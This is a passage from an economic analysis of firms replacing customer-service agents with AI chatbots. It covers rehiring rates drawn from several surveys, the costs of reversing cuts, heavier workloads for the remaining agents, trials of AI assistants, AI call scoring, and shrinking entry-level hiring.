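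Accepting lower quality may even have been profitable for Klarna. Its revenue of $903 million in the third quarter of 2025 works out at about $32 a year per active user. In the earlier example, an agent costs $6, a chatbot costs $1, and each failure carries a 10% chance of losing the customer. If a lost customer would have stayed three more years, a failure costs Klarna about $15.50 in repeat work and lost revenue. Klarna could then accept a chatbot that solves up to 32 fewer problems in every 100 than the agent. The 10% figure is invented, but Klarna's low revenue per user helps explain why it kept the assistant after admitting that quality had suffered.

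The same reasoning explains why Siemiatkowski told the podcast that staff who deal with large retailers such as Nike and Shein would remain vital. Most of Klarna's income comes from merchants' fees, so losing one large retailer would cost it far more than losing one shopper.

Leggett suspects that Klarna's stock-market listing in September 2025 also played a part, because the company pushed to cut costs while preparing for it. Impressive savings appeal to investors, but so does a promise that customers can always reach a person, which Siemiatkowski made four months before the listing. By February 2026, the share price had fallen by about 59%. The fall is not evidence that poor service drove customers away, because the number of users was still growing quickly when Klarna reported its results in November.

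Fear of falling behind may explain why firms cut staff before they have measured properly. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, which Ivanova cites, 64% said this fear drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the benefits. Only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. The survey covers AI projects of every kind, so the figures for customer service may differ.

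Union pressure exposed a mistake that Commonwealth Bank had already made. The bank reversed the cuts days before a further hearing scheduled for 25 August, and in the same week as a government meeting on economic reform where unions were pushing for a review of AI rules. The timing suggests that it wanted to avoid a public fight. But the union could win so quickly only because managers were already paying overtime to cope with the calls. If calls had really fallen enough to justify the cuts, the same pressure might have won better redundancy terms without reversing them.

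Without a union, the bank could have corrected the error quietly by recruiting again a few months later under another job title. It could also have avoided announcing any redundancies by leaving jobs unfilled as agents left. At the American turnover rate of about 40% a year, 45 agents would have left in less than three weeks, and even at 10% a year it would have taken only about ten weeks. The bank could have monitored call volumes and started hiring again when they kept rising.

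Klarna shrank in roughly this way, by leaving vacancies unfilled and ordering less work from outsourcers. If a firm that shrinks like this cuts too far, it can order more hours from the same outsourcer the next month, and nobody outside the firm will count that as a reversal.

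## How often firms rehire after cutting staff for AI

Firms can undo a cut without telling anyone, so the well-known cases can't be used to estimate how common reversals are. Rates from surveys of managers, surveys of workers and personnel records range from about 5% to nearly 70%, partly because some sources count firms that restored any work at all and others count the people who returned.

### Gartner's surveys of customer service

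In October 2025, 20% of 321 customer-service leaders had cut agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and handled more contacts, according to Gartner's *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025). Gibson's *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (2026) reports that 21% of 275 leaders in a later survey had made such cuts, even though models had improved a lot between the two surveys.

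Firms that cut agents cut an average of 16.7% of them over 18 months. If all the firms were the same size, that would be about 3.5% of the agents across all firms, including those that made no cuts. At the American turnover rate of 40% a year, about 60 agents leave for every 100 positions in the same period.

Other questions produce higher figures. Gartner (2026) also reported from the autumn 2025 survey that 31% of leaders had made or planned layoffs in response to AI by early 2027, and that 63% were shrinking their frontline teams by not replacing people who left. Fortune (2026) describes another Gartner study in which 80% of businesses reported workforce reductions, though that figure covers only businesses that had piloted AI or autonomous technology.

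In the later customer-service survey, 7% of leaders said their organisations had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to rehire within 18 months. Dividing the 7% by the 21% that had cut agents suggests that a third of those firms have rehired. That is about 19 of 58 firms in a survey of 275 leaders, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way.

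The two percentages may also describe different firms. The 21% had cut agents because of AI, but the 7% had rehired after "previous reductions", which may have had other causes. If AI caused the cuts at only 10 of the 19 firms that rehired, the reversal rate falls to 17%.

The share of firms that rehire doesn't show how many jobs came back, because a firm that rehires one agent counts as much as one that rehires a hundred. Suppose three firms each dismiss 100 agents and one of them takes back ten. A third of the firms have rehired, but about 3% of the jobs have returned. The count may also include ordinary recruitment. With 40% annual turnover, a firm that shrinks from 600 agents to 500 still has to hire about 200 a year to stay at 500, and some managers may call that rehiring.

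The final rehiring rate could also be higher than the observed one, because many of the cuts are recent. Suppose firms spread their cuts evenly over the 18 months before the survey, and those that reversed them did so after exactly a year. Only cuts from the first six months could have been reversed by the time of the survey, so the final rate would be three times the observed one.

### Will half of them rehire by 2027?

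Gartner (2025) predicted in June that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. The following February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had already cut staff and attributed the cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles.

If all 19 firms that rehired were among the 58 that had cut agents because of AI, ten more would be enough to reach half. About 30 leaders planned to rehire, so the prediction that half would rehire by 2027 could come true if a third of them followed through, provided their firms had also cut because of AI and hadn't already rehired. But their plans run into 2028, so the prediction looks plausible if "by 2027" means the end of that year and unlikely if it means the start.

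Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, told Gibson that the early rehiring supports the prediction. The rehiring is at least consistent with it, but the prediction's wording about different job titles makes it hard to test. A firm that dismisses agents and later recruits people to review a chatbot's conversations might or might not call that rehiring. In the October 2025 survey, 42% of organisations were hiring for specialised AI roles. If those jobs count as similar work, the prediction could come true even if no agents returned to answering calls.

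In September, Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2029 firms will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because of AI. This figure is a share of employees rather than firms, and it isn't limited to customer service. It is compatible with the February prediction. For example, if every firm had cut the same number of jobs, half of them could each restore 60% of those jobs, which would satisfy both forecasts.

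### Other surveys of managers

The staffing company Robert Half has surveyed hiring managers in several fields. In its July 2026 US survey, 32% of managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI said they later had to reinstate the same or similar roles (Hong, 2026, *AI rebounding*). In its Canadian survey of 1,365 hiring managers, the figure was 34% (HR Reporter, *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*). In an earlier US survey it was 29% overall and highest in finance, at 44% (TechSpot, 2026, *The AI boomerang effect*).

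Robert Half is inconsistent about whom these percentages describe. Its *Navigating the AI era* says that three in ten employers that eliminated positions later restored them, while its *The AI hiring paradox* says that three in ten of all employers did both. If 200 of 1,000 employers had cut jobs, 60 would have restored them on the first reading and 300 on the second, which is more than the 200 that made cuts. The first reading matches the Canadian survey and is far more plausible.

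The sources also describe the cause of the cuts differently. Both Robert Half pages refer to cuts made "after implementing AI", whereas Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) describes roles eliminated primarily because of AI. A firm that cuts staff after installing a chatbot may have done so for an unrelated reason, such as closing an unprofitable office. Robert Half is also paid to find workers for employers, so it benefits if they conclude that they cut too many jobs.

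In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 senior business leaders by the software company Orgvue, 39% said they had made cuts because of AI, and 55% of that group said it was the wrong decision. Leaders can regret a cut without rehiring anyone, so this doesn't show how many firms rehired. Orgvue also sells workforce-planning software, so it gains if firms think they planned badly. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* credits a 55% regret figure to the research company Forrester, but this is probably Orgvue's number and shouldn't count as a second survey.

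In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester expects firms to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. Like Gartner, Forrester sells advice to the firms it makes predictions about.

The highest rehiring rate comes from Careerminds, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. In February 2026 it surveyed 600 human-resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. Tilo (2026) reports in *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI driven cuts* that 32.7% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had rehired for 25–50% of the roles, and 35.6% for more than half. So 68% had refilled at least a quarter of the roles they cut. If all the organisations with AI-led layoffs had cut the same number of roles, they would have refilled between 26% and 60% of them overall.

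Careerminds' rate is about twice Robert Half's, even though its threshold is stricter. The difference may be due to who answered, since human-resources leaders see hiring across a whole firm and a manager may see only one team. Just over half of the human-resources leaders said they had rehired within six months. The survey covered only layoffs from the previous twelve months, so it missed slower reversals and can't show that reversals are usually quick.

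### Workers' answers and personnel records

According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), SHL, a company that sells tests of employees' skills, surveyed 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain online in June and July 2026. In the United States, 19.1% said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had later asked them back, compared with 13% in Britain.

Hong's headline presents the American figure as a share of the workers whom AI replaced, but it is a share of everyone in the US sample. Applied to the roughly 160 million employed Americans, it would mean about 30 million people. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted only about 176,000 announced job cuts for which employers cited AI from the start of 2025 to October 2026. Announcements miss many small cuts, but they can hardly miss more than 99% of all cuts. Many respondents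 probably counted smaller changes, such as software taking over part of their job. SHL's figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often firms reverse AI job cuts. It also covers invitations to return, whether or not the worker accepted.

Personnel records don't depend on how respondents interpret a survey question. The workplace-software company Visier examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that 5.3% of those laid off later returned to the same employer (Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025)). The rate has been fairly stable since 2018, though it rose recently and Visier couldn't explain why. Most of this rehiring therefore reflects ordinary business practice that predates language models.

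Visier's figure covers layoffs for any reason and excludes jobs that firms refill with new people. It could still be consistent with Gartner's much higher figure. If a third of firms each rehired a sixth of the people they had laid off, between 5% and 6% of all laid-off workers would return.

### Cuts blamed on AI and reversals kept quiet

Employers cited AI in 121,401 announced US job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to Challenger's figures in Hong's article. The reason employers gave may not be the real one. Investors may prefer a cut that sounds like modernisation to one that follows weak sales. NJBIA's *Survey finds 6 in 10 companies make AI the scapegoat for layoffs* reports that only 9% of companies said AI had fully replaced certain roles. Ross also says broader economic conditions influenced most of the recent cuts in customer service.

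When firms wrongly attribute job cuts to AI, the measured reversal rate can be too high or too low. A firm that cuts agents during a slump and blames AI may rehire when orders recover, which looks like a chatbot failure, or never rehire because orders stay low, which looks like a success. In Robert Half's US survey, 39% of the managers who had restored roles gave higher demand as a reason, about as many as cited the need for human oversight. Managers could give several reasons, so the survey doesn't show how many reversals had nothing to do with AI's performance.

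Firms also have reasons to hide a reversal. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told the Associated Press that companies don't always publicise them, since shareholders may have liked the original cuts (Bussewitz, 2026). The press keeps retelling the same few cases, such as Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and, outside customer service, Ford, which hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers after its AI quality-control tools disappointed. Press coverage is therefore a poor guide to how often firms rehire, because it misses hidden reversals and its repetition makes reversals seem more common than the known cases can prove.

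*Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026) argues that frequent reversals would not mean that automation as a whole is in retreat. If firms eventually restored 30% of the 121,401 jobs cut, about 85,000 would still be gone. The yearly number of cuts attributed to AI has also more than doubled.

### What it costs to bring people back

An agent at the median American wage costs about $43,000 a year before benefits. A firm that dismisses one and refills the job six months later saves about $21,400 in wages. Recruiting and training the replacement costs $10,000–20,000, by the estimates given earlier, which is roughly half to nearly all of that saving. Severance pay and the cost of the chatbot can easily use up the rest.

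Orgvue estimates that firms spend $1.27 on severance, unemployment insurance and other overlooked costs for every dollar they save through layoffs. That may be right for a cut that a firm soon reverses, but it is hard to believe for one that lasts several years, because the firm pays severance once and saves the wages every year.

The cost of lost knowledge is harder to estimate. Nicole Gorton of Robert Half told Information Age that client relationships and technical context are costly to rebuild. A former agent who returns brings much of this back and so has some bargaining power. If rehiring that person saves $10,000 in recruitment and training, the firm could pay them 10% more for over two years and still save money.

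Among workers in SHL's survey who said their employer had asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay increase, 42% wanted guarantees of job security and 40% wanted to know how the firm would use AI in their role. Only 8% would refuse to return under any circumstances. In a 2023 Glassdoor poll of 6,000 professionals, 58% said they would never go back to a company that had laid them off, according to Fortune (2023), but many of them, unlike the SHL group, were presumably imagining an invitation to return. Beaumont told Bussewitz that many people don't want to return, which seems inconsistent with her company's 8% figure.

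Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, advises returning workers to seek a one-year renewable contract with a payout if the firm ends it early. Whether they can get one depends on their other job options. If Forrester is right that jobs will return offshore or at lower wages, many firms will rebuild their teams without offering such terms, often with different people.

### The range the data allow

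| Evidence | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, customer service | firms that rehired anyone, if all had cut because of AI | about 33% |
| Robert Half, several fields | managers whose firms restored a role after AI-related cuts | 29–34% |
| Careerminds, several fields | firms that refilled at least a quarter of the roles | 68% |
| Careerminds, same survey | roles refilled, if all firms cut equally | 26–60% |
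| Visier, all layoffs | people who returned to the same employer | 5.3% |

Between a fifth and a half of the firms that cut staff because of AI have probably since restored some of the work. Careerminds' result would put the share higher, but no other result supports it. For customer service, the estimate depends on Gartner's 19 firms, and the true rate could be below a fifth if many of them cut staff for other reasons.

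The share of cut jobs that were restored is much less certain than the share of firms that rehired. Any figure from about 5% to 60% fits some of the data, but the lower half of that range is more likely because a firm can count as having rehired after restoring only a few positions. If a third of firms restored half the jobs they cut, about 17% of the jobs would have come back.

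## What happens to the workers who remain

A firm that never rehires anyone still needs agents for the contacts its chatbot can't handle. These agents' work changes even if their title, pay and targets stay the same.

### A day without the easy contacts

Suppose a customer-service agent spends six hours a day handling contacts. Two-thirds of the contacts are easy and take three minutes each, and the rest are hard and take twelve. The firm introduces a chatbot that handles half of the easy contacts, and later a better one that handles all of them.

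| One agent's day | No chatbot | Chatbot takes half of the easy contacts | Chatbot takes all the easy contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy contacts | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Hard contacts | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Average handling time | 6 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Chance that the next contact is hard | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Time for each hard contact under a six-minute target | 12 minutes | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |

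With the better chatbot, the agent handles half as many contacts as before but 50% more hard ones. Average handling time doubles even though the agent works just as fast. If managers keep the old target of six minutes, the agent has to finish each hard contact in half the time it needs or pass the customer on.

An easy contact also gives an agent a short rest after a difficult one. Agents lose that rest when a chatbot takes the easy contacts, and the pauses between contacts shrink too if the firm cuts too many agents. In the earlier staffing example, a chatbot takes all the simple calls and the firm halves its staff from 28 to 14. Each remaining agent still takes about 14 calls an hour, but they are all difficult, and the average pause between them falls from 72 seconds to 27.

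In MaxContact's *Workload squeeze*, a survey of 300 British contact-centre managers for 2025–26, 52.6% said agents' workloads had risen, up from 42% in 2024. MaxContact also reported that average handling time was unchanged, so the extra load may come from more contacts or more tiring ones rather than longer ones.

Customers may also be angrier by the time they reach a person. *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026) describes a customer who has tried the help pages and the chatbot and is extremely frustrated when an agent finally answers. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers, who reported an average of 10.08 complaints a day after the introduction of AI, compared with 8.55 before (summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Of these workers, 63.1% had dealt with complaints that AI caused. The sample is small and workers may have recalled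 the earlier figure from memory, but a rise of 18% is plausible. On Taobao, agents put less effort into chats with angry customers that they took over, though they did slightly better in the chats they handled alone.

### AI that helps the agent

Firms can also give the remaining agents an AI assistant. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 agents who provided technical support by chat for a large American software firm. The assistant used one of OpenAI's GPT models to suggest replies, which agents were free to ignore. The firm introduced it gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

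Agents with the AI assistant solved 14% more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. They also learned something, because they remained more productive than before even when the assistant broke down. Customers treated agents better and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. In a 2024 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 15% and found that the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse service.

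Alibaba tested a similar assistant in early 2024 with 5,940 Taobao agents, all in their first year. A randomly chosen 2,895 of them received suggestions about what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found small average gains. Agents identified problems 7.9% faster, finished chats 1.1% sooner and got ratings 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats, which partly explains the small gains.

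With the assistant, ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings but fell by 0.28 points for the top fifth. The top agents' customers were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to come back. Taobao agents handle two or three chats at once, and the best ones spent more time away from each chat when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues think this interrupted the agents' work, because these agents also replied more slowly and more of their customers returned within ten minutes.

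The effects at both ends may be exaggerated, however. An agent's earlier rating came from only about 33 customers, so some agents were in the bottom fifth through bad luck and would have improved anyway. Comparing them with equally low-rated agents who had no assistant should correct for this. But the bottom fifth of agents with the assistant improved by 0.80 points, about the same as the estimated effect. This implies that those without it didn't improve at all, which would be surprising if some of them had also been rated low through bad luck.

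Zhang and Narayandas ran a year-long experiment with 138 agents and more than 250,000 chats. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, suggested replies helped agents answer 22% faster, and would help a brand-new agent answer about 70% faster. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably friendlier, but those with repeat complaints barely did. If a chatbot had already failed a customer, a very fast reply made the customer suspect that the agent was a bot too, and slower replies worked better.

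In a telemarketing trial, by contrast, the most skilled agents gained most from working with AI. An AI caller made the first, scripted part of a credit-card sales call and passed only interested people to a human. The company randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers to teams with or without the AI caller, and 40 agents from the top and bottom of its skill range took part. The Translational Research Center's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025) reports that agents who worked with the AI caller successfully answered 2.33 times as many questions not covered in training as agents who worked without it, and nearly doubled credit-card sales.

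| Trial | What the AI did | Who gained most | Effect on the best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | suggested replies | new and less skilled agents | slightly faster, slightly worse service |
| Taobao | suggested a diagnosis and a solution | agents with the lowest ratings | lower ratings, more repeat contacts |
| Zhang and Narayandas | suggested replies | new agents | smaller gains for experienced agents |
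| Telemarketing | took over the scripted first stage | the most skilled agents | largest gains |

### Why the experiments disagree

In the first three trials, the AI gave agents knowledge that the best of them already had. In the telemarketing trial, it took over the easy part of the job and left agents the part that requires skill. A chatbot that handles the easy contacts does the same, so the 34% gain for new agents is a poor guide to how they will cope with only hard contacts.

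In interviews reported by Luo, Jia and colleagues in *From Mundane to Creative*, skilled telemarketers felt elated by the new arrangement. Less skilled agents felt nervous and demoralised because nearly every call was now a real conversation with a demanding customer. Most of the skilled agents wanted the AI to do more, while many of the less skilled agents wanted its role to stay the same.

A firm can use both a chatbot for customers and an assistant for its agents, as Taobao did. Its customers reached an agent only after the chatbot had failed to help them, yet the weaker agents still gained from the assistant. So an assistant may offset some of the difficulty that a chatbot adds to agents' work.

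The trials also measured different things. Taobao's best agents identified problems 3.9% faster with the assistant, but their ratings fell, so a firm that looked only at speed would have concluded that the assistant helped them. An assistant also doesn't give agents more authority or fix underlying problems such as repeated late deliveries. Taobao's rules on what agents could offer stayed the same, which probably explains why customers came back just as often.

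Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in their review that novices tend to gain most on simple tasks, while results for complex tasks are mixed. They warn that some novices may just paste in the AI's answer. Taobao agents sent suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. But the breakdowns at the software firm suggest that agents do learn from an assistant, at least in technical support.

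### Stress, monitoring and pay

An AI assistant can make the job easier but less satisfying. In 2021 an American meal-delivery company gave its chat agents an assistant at randomly chosen dates, and agents rated their mood every day. Zhang and Narayandas estimate in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* that mood improved by about two points on a seven-point scale among agents who worked only in chat. It fell by about one point among those who also answered phones or emails, apparently because work felt worse without the assistant than with it. Agents with the assistant were less often unhappy, but also less often very happy. Many had enjoyed solving customers' problems themselves and found clicking on a suggested answer less satisfying.

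AI also makes it cheap to monitor agents. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but software can score every one. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, uses OpenAI's technology to grade calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026). Its workers called the system "oppressive and dystopian", bdnews24 reported in *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026).

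*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers in British telecoms and finance. Employers constantly recorded 81.3% of them, usually with software that also scores the emotional tone of the call. Union representatives from eight call centres said these scores can change an agent's variable pay by up to 40%. An agent with £3,000 a year in variable pay could therefore lose £1,200 because of a bad score.

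Some workers' scores fell without explanation after the software arrived, and many representatives suspect that it penalises accents or disadvantages neurodiverse staff. A harder mix of contacts could also lower scores. If the software gave easy contacts an average of 90 points and hard ones 70, the average score of the agent in the table above would fall from 83 to 80 after the first chatbot and to 70 after the second, even though the agent's work was no worse. An employer that links pay to these scores would then cut the agent's pay because the chatbot was handling the easy contacts.

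Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to the software where managers could correct its mistakes and workers could challenge a score. But few workers seem ready to make such a challenge. *CWU's T&FS*, a page by Britain's Communication Workers Union, reports a 2024 survey in which 95% of the union's telecoms and finance members had never tried to find out how a particular workplace technology operates. In the Korean survey, only 1.5% said management had consulted workers before introducing AI. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of such systems from December 2027, while Britain has no law specific to AI.

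Monitoring can also push skilled staff to hurry. Call-centre nurses at the American health company Kaiser complained that surveillance tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety, according to CapRadio's *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026).

There is no sign yet that harder work is driving agents out in large numbers. MaxContact put annual turnover in Britain at 31.2%, only one percentage point higher than a year earlier. Turnover was high long before language models, and an AI assistant can reduce it among new agents, as it did at the software firm.

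### Agents at outsourcers abroad

Most of the agents at the software firm worked in the Philippines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that many agents in this industry work overnight to serve customers during American business hours. They found, in the later version of their paper, that the assistant improved the English of agents outside the United States. Better English removes one reason for American firms to pay more for agents at home, so outsourcers in the Philippines and India could win some of the work of handling harder customer inquiries.

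Low wages also protect these agents to some extent, because replacing them saves the client less. But the chatbot can make the remaining contacts unprofitable for the outsourcer. At the earlier price of $2.50 per contact, an agent with the original mix in the table brings in $25 per hour spent on contacts. That falls to $20 when the chatbot takes half of the easy contacts and to $12.50 when it takes them all. Unless the client agrees to a higher price, the outsourcer has to accept a lower margin, pay its agents less or make them work faster. The client can also order fewer hours, as Klarna did, and leave any dismissals to the outsourcer.

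### Fewer jobs for beginners

Firms that need fewer agents can stop hiring, which mostly affects young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers. The number of customer-service agents aged 22 to 25 fell considerably after late 2022, while the number of older agents kept growing. The number of young software developers also fell.

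Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) rank all occupations by how much of the work language models could do. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, they report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with 15% lower in the data to July 2025. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and mainly from occupations in which people use AI to automate tasks.

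These figures cover all exposed occupations, not just customer service. Experienced workers overall show no such gap, but the 2025 version found that the gap extended to workers up to age 40 in occupations with few college graduates. Customer service typically requires only a high-school diploma, so experience may protect its agents less than it protects programmers.

AI may not be the main cause of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of it opened before generative AI was widespread, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the method. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

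The most serious challenge comes from Meng and Chen's *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used public data to compare young workers in exposed jobs with those in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. In employment records up to late 2025, the estimated loss for young workers in exposed jobs was about 16%. In a national household survey up to September 2026, one method put the loss at about 12% and another at 2%, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

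They then applied the first comparison to the periods around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and found losses of 15–18%, so young workers can fall behind in this way without AI. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, while this time they show no clear loss.

Studies that observe which firms use AI address the question more directly, but they disagree. According to Meng and Chen, one American study found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, unlike the Danish study mentioned earlier. In France, employers hired fewer young people into permanent jobs highly exposed to AI but also ended fewer of their contracts, which helps those who already have such jobs. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), a response to the payroll study, Iscenko and Curto Millet welcome that study's attention to young workers because of what is at stake for education and training.

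Evidence indicates that jobs for young customer-service agents at American firms have fallen. AI probably contributed, because the agents' work is easy to automate, but nobody has measured how much of the fall it caused.

### Where the next specialists come from

Firms use first-line jobs to train staff, see who is good at the work and choose whom to promote. Agents learn the written procedures within weeks. Learning which rule to bend for an upset customer, or which fault lies behind a vague complaint, takes much longer and comes from dealing with customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this tacit knowledge and think it may be what shields experienced workers from AI.

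Suppose a firm has 100 first-line agents and 20 specialists. Each year 15% of the specialists leave and 4% of the first-line agents become ready for promotion, which gives the firm four candidates for three vacancies. If a chatbot lets the firm cut the first line to 40, it gets only 1.6 candidates a year. After one year it is one or two specialists short, which may go unnoticed. After five years it has only about 15 specialists to handle as many hard contacts as before.

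The firm could hire specialists from competitors, but not if those competitors have all cut their first-line support staff too. Each firm has a reason to leave the training to others, because a trained agent can take those skills to another employer.

AI can also speed up training. In Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, the assistant gave new agents an advantage equal to nearly five months of experience. A firm could therefore give beginners harder customer contacts sooner and have an experienced colleague check their work.

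The firm could also keep some easy contacts for beginners. If an agent costs $6 per contact and the chatbot $1, letting a beginner practise on 1,000 contacts that the chatbot could have solved costs an extra $5,000. At 40 contacts a day, that is five weeks of practice. The expense is small compared with the cost of replacing an agent, but the firm has to pay it now to train a specialist it may not need for years.

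A firm that stops training workers is relying on models to learn to handle the hard contacts before its specialists leave. This may happen, given how fast models have improved, but even the best ones still struggle with bank support. The models also depend partly on the people they replace. The software firm's assistant learned from the chats of the firm's best agents, who generally get nothing extra for this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that without such contributions, AI may be worse at learning to solve new problems.
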